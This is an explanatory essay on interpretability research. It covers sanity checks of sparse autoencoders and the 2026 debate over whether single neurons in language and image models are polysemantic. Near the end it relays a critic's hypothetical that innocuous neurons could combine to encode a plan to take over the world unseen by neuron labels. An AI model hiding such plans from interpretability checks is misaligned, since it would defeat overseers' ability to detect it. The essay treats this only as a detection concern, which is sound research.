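The difference between trained and random networks is much clearer in chess. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from chess games, and on a random copy. Single features detected facts about the board with a score of 0.48 for the trained network and 0.11 for the random one. Rebuilding the whole board from the features scored 0.85 and 0.01. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAE missed a good deal of the board information in the trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in language often line up with rare words, whereas a chess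 concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way. SAEs can therefore pick up learned information, but the usual scores are poor at showing it on language.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main tests used the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder at random values. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions change as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

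The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and automated descriptions of their features scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90. The researchers also tried to edit single facts, for example by copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. On this test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

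However, a feature can change a lot during training while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept's direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If r is the starting direction and t is a concept's direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6t satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Training could therefore raise the cosine between each feature in the soft-frozen dictionary and a concept from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

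Completely fixed directions did worse on most tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts. They did as well as trained directions only when the researchers probed for a concept with the single best feature, where both had an accuracy of 0.70 in one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Shi and colleagues report that fixed random directions also did much worse than trained ones in a separate test, which involved editing a few features to change which name GPT-2 chose to complete a sentence. Tests that change the network's behaviour in a specific way therefore tend to separate real learning from chance better than descriptions do.

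Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. They counted a direction as found if its cosine with a dictionary entry was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK SAEs found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK SAEs found 43% and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Good reconstruction is thus poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

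### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAE features were the network's own units, a larger dictionary would add missing units and leave the existing ones unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defined such "canonical" units as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Leask and colleagues tested the last two requirements, mainly on GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

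Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by copying features into it from a larger one and measuring whether reconstruction improves. Features whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features with close counterparts usually made it worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Replacing the counterparts with these features, instead of adding them, generally improved reconstruction.

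For example, the SAE with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest directions in the SAE with 768 features have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On text that activates the feature, error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 in the smaller SAE and from 2.23 to 2.52 in the larger one. Shi and colleagues report that adding all such new features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by about 10%.

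To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

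The parts explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so they leave much of each feature unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't test whether the network itself combines "scientist" and "Germany" when it reads about Einstein. The experiment is stronger evidence that SAE features are not basic than that their parts are basic.

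The sparsity penalty favors SAEs that combine features. For example, replacing two features with a single "glasses and beard" feature halved the penalty. A study by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, gives a more extreme example. Its data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find, but a random dictionary with 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

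The sparsity penalty can also make a feature fail to respond where its description says it should, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a network represents facial hair along w₁ and moustaches along w₂, two directions of length 1 at right angles. Everyone with a moustache has facial hair, so their activation vector is w₁ + w₂. Two dictionaries rebuild every face exactly:

| Dictionary | Active for a beard without a moustache | Active for a moustache | Penalty for a moustache |
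|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | w₁ | w₁ and w₂ | 2 |
| w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | w₁ | w₁ + w₂ only | √2, or about 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the "facial hair" feature switches off for anyone with a moustache. The feature's strongest examples would still all show facial hair, so looking at them would not reveal the gap. Shi and colleagues also report that Chanin and colleagues found a case in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" and a feature for that particular word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, and no other feature had a comparable effect.

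The remaining requirement is uniqueness. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 features from different random starts, and 94% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Larger or differently trained dictionaries may agree less. Shi and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The features that don't reappear mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but together they occupy similar subspaces in each run. This resembles the linear autoencoder, where training determines the space but not its axes.

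### Features that lie on curves

All these tests treat a feature as a single direction, which doesn't suit every property. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activation vectors of questions with the same answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. The model's output probabilities formed a loop too, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right one.

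The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a one-dimensional "manifold") through the averages. They then compared distances between activation vectors with distances between the model's outputs, and found a closer match when they measured along the curve:

| Subject of the questions | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
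| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A straight path between two points on a loop leaves the loop. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distance from the seven days ranges from 0.81 to 1.22, so it represents none of them well. The halfway point along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

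When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the model's activations along the curve from one day to another, its answer passed smoothly through the days between. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The smooth result is partly expected, because the researchers fitted the curve through the average activations for those days. They also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs pass through the days in order. The path they found bent in much the same way as the curve, which is better evidence that the curve matters to how the model works.

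*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, where several of these researchers work, gives a visual example. A small model predicts the next picture of a car in a valley from the current picture and a push to the left or right. Its activation vectors for different car positions lie along a curve. Moving along the curve makes the car in the predicted picture roll smoothly up and down the hill. A straight line between two points on the curve passes through regions where the predicted picture is garbled. Where the line crosses another part of the curve, the car jumps to that position.

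An SAE can reconstruct a curve from straight directions, but it tends to split the curve into pieces. For example, four directions (right, left, up and down) are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle of weekdays. If Monday is at the right, Tuesday is 51° around from it and needs activations of 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to 1.40. A dictionary with one direction per day needs only a single activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty favours seven separate features that do not represent the order of the days.

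Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the compact solution "capture" and the one with separate pieces "shattering". They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found something in between, which they call "dilution", where many partly redundant features each cover a region of the curve. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

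Descriptions of the individual features can then be accurate without revealing the structure the features form together. Goodfire found a surface on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The SAE features that reconstruct it have labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', statistical correlation and the sides of triangles, but none about rhyme. Bhalla and colleagues could often recover such structures by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but not by grouping features with similar directions. They consider the grouping a workaround because many features belong to more than one structure.

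Another option is to look for groups from the start. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together. They applied this to InceptionV1, an image network where earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. One block represented the rotation of curves continuously, while each neuron or SAE feature covered only part of it. In DINOv3, another image network, they allowed 16 dimensions per block, but blocks typically used two to four.

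They conclude that most visual concepts in the model have several dimensions. But a method that looks for blocks will also group correlated one-dimensional features, so the count depends on the method. They write that "a featurizer is a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured". Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE builds in assumptions about how networks encode concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect.

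### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAE features might still be useful for detecting or changing things even if they are not the network's own units. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary linear probes (logistic regression) trained on the activation vectors. The study covered four conditions in which SAE features might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions, and combining them with other methods didn't consistently help. The ordinary probes may have done better on average because they can use everything in the activation vector, including what the SAE fails to rebuild.

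Attempts to change a model's behaviour gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, tried to make Gemma models mention each of 500 concepts and scored the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for mentioning the concept.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| A small trained edit to the activations | 0.543 |
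| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Strengthening an SAE feature | 0.165 |

A 2026 reply by Jørgensen and Hansen suggests that much of the SAEs' poor score came from choosing the wrong features. Wu and colleagues had selected features using automatically generated labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected them using labelled examples instead, SAEs performed almost as well as a model fine-tuned for the task, although prompting was still better.

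Both comparisons used concepts that the researchers had named in advance, which suits methods trained on labelled examples. SAEs are attractive mainly because they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, and Shi and colleagues note that these tests do not measure that benefit.

### What people see in a feature

Human judgement has the same problem as automated scores. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of sentences and asked whether they saw a pattern. For sentences that most strongly activated a single entry of BERT's activation vector, people found a pattern in 80% of the sets, across 25 entries. The figure was 82% for 33 random directions and 14% for 29 sets of sentences picked at random.

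The similarities people saw were real, but they appeared just as often for random directions as for the network's own neurons. Sentences that lie far out in the same direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction is. The pattern also depended on the text. One entry of the vector had three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each of three collections of sentences.

People's descriptions of features can nevertheless be accurate enough to be useful. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from text in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They identified 67 SAE features in Pythia-70M that influenced the answer. A person read the features' descriptions and examples and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-affected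 group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Removing 55 features at random left it at 24.4%. For this to work, the person's interpretations had to be largely right, at least about which features concerned gender.

### Using SAE features as evidence about a network

Suppose an SAE trained on a face network has a feature that responds to glasses. To test whether the network uses it, one can change the feature and compare the effect on recognition with that of equally large changes along random directions. A feature found by searching a large dictionary, as SCOUT does for baldness, should also be compared with the best one from the same search on an SAE with frozen random directions, because the best of thousands of features can look good by chance.

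The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence. If no SAE feature responds to glasses, the dictionary may be too small, or features for particular kinds of glasses may have absorbed the general one. A probe is a better first test of whether the network contains the information. Likewise, if a "glasses" feature stays off for a photograph of someone in sunglasses, that doesn't show that the network missed the glasses.

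Claims about how many features a network has, or how finely it divides a concept, depend heavily on the SAE's settings. If a dictionary has separate features for faces turned 20° and 40° to the left, the network may still represent head rotation as one continuous curve. Training SAEs of other sizes and from other random starts would show whether the division is stable, but all of them could divide the curve in the same way. It would also help to check whether the activation vectors form a curve for a series of photographs in which the head gradually turns.

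## Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that neurons are polysemantic, argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

### The case for mixing

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a group of connected neurons in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among neurons used for other features, and that later neurons could recover it.

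Some neurons in other networks also respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, another image network, where one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In a small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

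Two results from 2023 suggested that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had a language model write explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 of them (1.7%) were interpretable.

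Superposition could explain why single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts, since features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. If so, neurons would be the wrong thing to study, and researchers would need a second model, such as an SAE, to separate the features.

But a polysemantic neuron doesn't establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes of polysemanticity, including features at right angles that don't line up with the neurons, as in the four-pixel autoencoder, and features with a nonlinear code. For example, a neuron could output 1 for glasses and 2 for a hat, and a later layer could still tell them apart. *MonoQPM* (2026) studies a type of image classifier whose structure prevents superposition in its final features, so polysemantic neurons can be examined separately from superposition.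 According to *MonoQPM*, mixing reliably emerges when the data contain more relevant concepts than there are neurons and each output draws on many neurons.

The choice of activation function also affects how easily people can interpret neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that changing this function in a language model's MLP layers raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, with no loss in the model's performance. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

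### Cammarata's rereading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, says the canonical examples of polysemanticity are errors. After re-examining the pictures that activate the cat and car neuron, he argues that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both have. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it fires for the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common.

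The dobermann and the pool table are the most informative cases, because if the neuron detected "animal faces or vehicles", it should respond to the dobermann and not to the pool table. It would also be easy to test the neuron on a drawing of a bare V, or on a cat's face with the chin rounded off.

Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the car feature that spread into dog neurons. He now thinks it shows ordinary generalisation rather than storage, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

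His third argument concerns InceptionV1's last layer, in which the original researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the original layer hard to interpret, because any shortage would have remained after retraining.

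Evidence from InceptionV1's last layer is weaker evidence about other layers. The last layer has 1,024 neurons and the standard task has 1,000 classes, so almost every class could have its own neuron. A layer halfway through a language model has far more things to represent. Cammarata reports that the retrained network is broadly legible throughout, even when he varied its size.

### Recursive generalization

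Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains this mainly by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing, then during training begins to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

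Superposition and recursive generalization make opposite predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, a neuron combines concepts because they rarely occur at the same time, so their meanings don't help predict which ones it combines. Under recursive generalization, it combines concepts that are similar in some way to the network, and it should be possible to find the link. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still produces messy deep layers, and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret during training. They were expanding to cover reasonable, closely related concepts.

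The link between the things a neuron responds to can be hard to find. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in base64. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and the Bengali fitted too. In another case, a neuron for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated text, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool used to study it had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

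A long chain of small steps during training can lead a neuron to respond to inputs that seem unrelated, even though each step makes sense afterwards. Someone who knows only that a neuron detects "iy", for example, will not predict that it also responds to "do it yourself". Unlike in superposition, the training history explains why the neuron groups these inputs together.

The ResNet50 neurons would be a good test of how widely the idea applies. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, but this doesn't explain the tall birds. Lipstick and wild boars have no obvious link, though that is weak evidence that they are unrelated, since networks often use features that people don't.

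### Is a V-shape detector a template?

The cat and car neuron computes a dot product, so its weights form a template for the outputs of the previous layer. This template can't be a fixed picture of a V in pixels, because the neuron responds to a V made of fur, painted metal or flames. The effective template for one photograph is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels. It would probably follow the cat's cheeks in one picture and the car's bonnet in another.

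Since round shapes inhibit the neuron, its weights describe a contrast between pointed and round, much as the light-above-dark unit's weights describe a contrast in brightness. They don't describe a prototype, because no typical example could stand for a cat, a car and the corner of a pool table. The neuron is better described as measuring how pointed a shape is than as matching it to a stored V, and a unit of this kind may respond more strongly to an exaggerated V than to any real cat.

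### Ninety percent of neuron poles

In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often alongside minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU units in a face network have a single pole because their output is never negative. Many modern language models use SwiGLU neurons, which take two dot products with the same input, a gate reading and an "up" reading. The neuron passes the gate reading through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the up reading to get its activation. It then adds this activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream.

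| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.3w |

When the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream strongly in either direction along w, and these two directions, or poles, can serve different purposes. Cammarata counts each pole separately, which makes the figure easier to reach, because a neuron with cats at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two clean poles. In the toy models of superposition, the simplest way to fit in more features than dimensions was to put two features at opposite ends of one dimension. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and in many of those neurons the two jobs could be different.

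The figure also depends on which activations count. Suppose a neuron with a maximum activation of 10 is active on 1,000 tokens, and its main subject is the Titanic:

| Activation | Tokens | About the Titanic | Share if everything from this level up counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 80 | 72 | 92% |
| 2 to 5 | 300 | 120 | 53% |
| 0 to 2 | 600 | 60 | 27% |

Counting only activations above half the maximum would suggest that the neuron has one job, but counting all of them would show that it mostly responds to something else. Cammarata acknowledges in a note that the result depends on this choice. In the real model, the Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people close to him. He writes that counting weak activations mostly adds related subjects. In the sets he examined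 more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations, but the samples were small.

SAE features also become less specific when weakly active, as the Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer transformer did. Weak activations therefore give little reason to prefer SAE features to neurons, but they are a good reason to distrust any single score.

The older and newer figures measure different things:

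| Model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 2023 | Median score from a human rater, out of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by an automated method | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The two GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same network, so better tools and a different criterion must account for the whole difference between them. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The critics dispute how much of the rise comes from the tools and how much from the criterion.

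### Sparsity, modes and predictions

Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which many neurons sit in small separate networks and a router chooses a few of these networks for each token. The paper sets out three ways neurons could be useless for study. Neurons might rarely play an identifiable role by themselves, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

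They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the right next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for average performance on text.

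Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many roles a neuron has. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if they involve the same neurons, so the count depends less on whether a person sees a common theme. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with an overwhelming share of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare tornado mode. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

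The study also tested random directions as a baseline, because people had found patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its individual neurons. A small number of modes per neuron therefore favours neurons only to the extent that random directions have more modes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

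- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

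The first test is the easiest to pass. A judge who thought the Titanic neuron was about ships in general would do well against random text, because most random text has nothing to do with ships. Even a judge with 95% accuracy can be wrong most of the time when predicting that the neuron will fire. If the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out will activate it.

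The other two tests are more demanding. Guessing activations well enough to repair the model requires a description that gets right how strongly the neuron fires as well as what it fires on. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens shows that the agents had found what drives the neuron and could exaggerate it.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

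The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 with ordinary "dense" MLPs and six mixtures of experts. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token when its loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
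|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose, because the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons. The falling share makes each neuron more selective and so easier to label, but the rising number means that a full account of how the model handles a single token involves more neurons, up to a few hundred thousand.

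The group also found that the 7.8% in Goodfire's study leaves out an expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and would need 12% if they were all ranked together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It plans to test the 90% figure next.

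### What a neuron adds to the output

The studies so far mostly start from what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from what the neuron then does. They published their work on 23 November through Anthropic's fellows programme, and it addresses three objections that had turned researchers away from neurons:

1. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.
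2. The way a network represents a concept can change from one layer to the next, so neurons in different layers may be hard to compare.
3. Facts seem to be spread across many neurons.

An MLP neuron can affect later layers only by adding its activation times the fixed vector w to the residual stream. To read w, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. Averaged over positions and a thousand varied texts, these effects form a matrix for layer ℓ:

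J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying w by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the neuron tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the neuron's vector w is (1, −1). Suppose also that the J-lens assigns the direction (−2, 1) to the token "John" and (1, 0) to the token "ship". The dot products with w are −3 and 1. If we ignore the final rescaling, an activation of +4 lowers the score for "John" by 12 and raises the score for "ship" by 4. An activation of −4 does the reverse.

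One real neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, resembles the second case. When its gate is open, its activations are always negative, so it adds −w, which stands for "John". It does this in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its output represents "John" in both cases.

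Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons that look polysemantic may therefore respond to unrelated inputs that call for the same output. This finding is compatible with the low scores of 2023, because those were based on what neurons respond to rather than what they contribute.

The J-lens can make a neuron look more unified than it is. It has one direction for each token, so it can't separate two concepts that share a name. A model that answers questions about both John the Ripper and John the Evangelist must distinguish them by something other than the direction for "John". Concepts that take several tokens are harder to detect with the basic lens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

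On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Labels for outputs in different layers can therefore be compared.

Researchers tested the third objection by switching neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. The objection was partly correct, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so someone could work out how the model recalls it, though only by looking at many neurons.

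In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering a model. They chose neurons by what activates them and by what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is a good result because neurons, unlike an SAE, need no training of their own.

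### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agrees that Cammarata's work is interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

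The objection is hard to dismiss because almost any two things have something in common. One neuron in Cammarata's essay tracks the smug feeling of having bought the cheap version of something and found it better than the expensive one. If a single meaning can be that elaborate, many more neurons will count as having one, and the 90% figure will partly depend on how long people spend looking for a description that fits. Cammarata replies that the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron, and that a neuron with two or three related meanings is best treated as having a few grouped meanings.

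Testing predictions is a better way to settle this than arguing about words. If a description joins unrelated things after the fact, it should fail to predict when the neuron fires on inputs that its author hasn't seen. Goodfire's tests are a start, but they would be much harder to pass if they used similar cases instead of random text, such as passages about the Lusitania for the Titanic neuron.

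Analysis of weights suggests that some neurons contain several components. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, score a neuron's weights against every token in the vocabulary. They find that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens get extreme scores and the rest score close to average. For example, a list of 100 scores with one 10 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of 98, while a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Their method splits a neuron into separate readable components by searching for rotations that give high kurtosis, without running any text through the model. A neuron with several such components needs more than one label, though each label may be clear.

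### What labels for single neurons miss

Nanda also worries that neurons can mean something together that their labels don't show, even if every label is right. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A harmless example is the network that measures uneven lighting, where one neuron means "left cheek brighter", the other means "right cheek brighter", and only their sum measures unevenness. Larger networks have too many combinations to inspect one by one, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

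The toy network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons is a more serious case because its output depended on which set of neurons was active, so no label for a single neuron would have explained it. This happened when training used the fourth power of the error, but not when it used the usual squared error. Large language models train on a different loss, so neither result shows whether the same happens in them.

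Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represented related things, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did not test for dangerous plans, where the worry is that innocuous neurons could combine to represent something harmful.

Two other critics doubt how much labels would explain. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. A label such as "V shape" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the network uses it to decide between a cat and a car. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

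A network can have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In the toy example with glasses, a beard and a hat, two numbers store three features in superposition, and three ReLU units read them back, each with one clear meaning. A transformer has the same layout on a larger scale, because its MLP layers are usually much wider than its residual stream. SAEs trained on the residual stream could therefore be needed even if Cammarata is right about MLP neurons.

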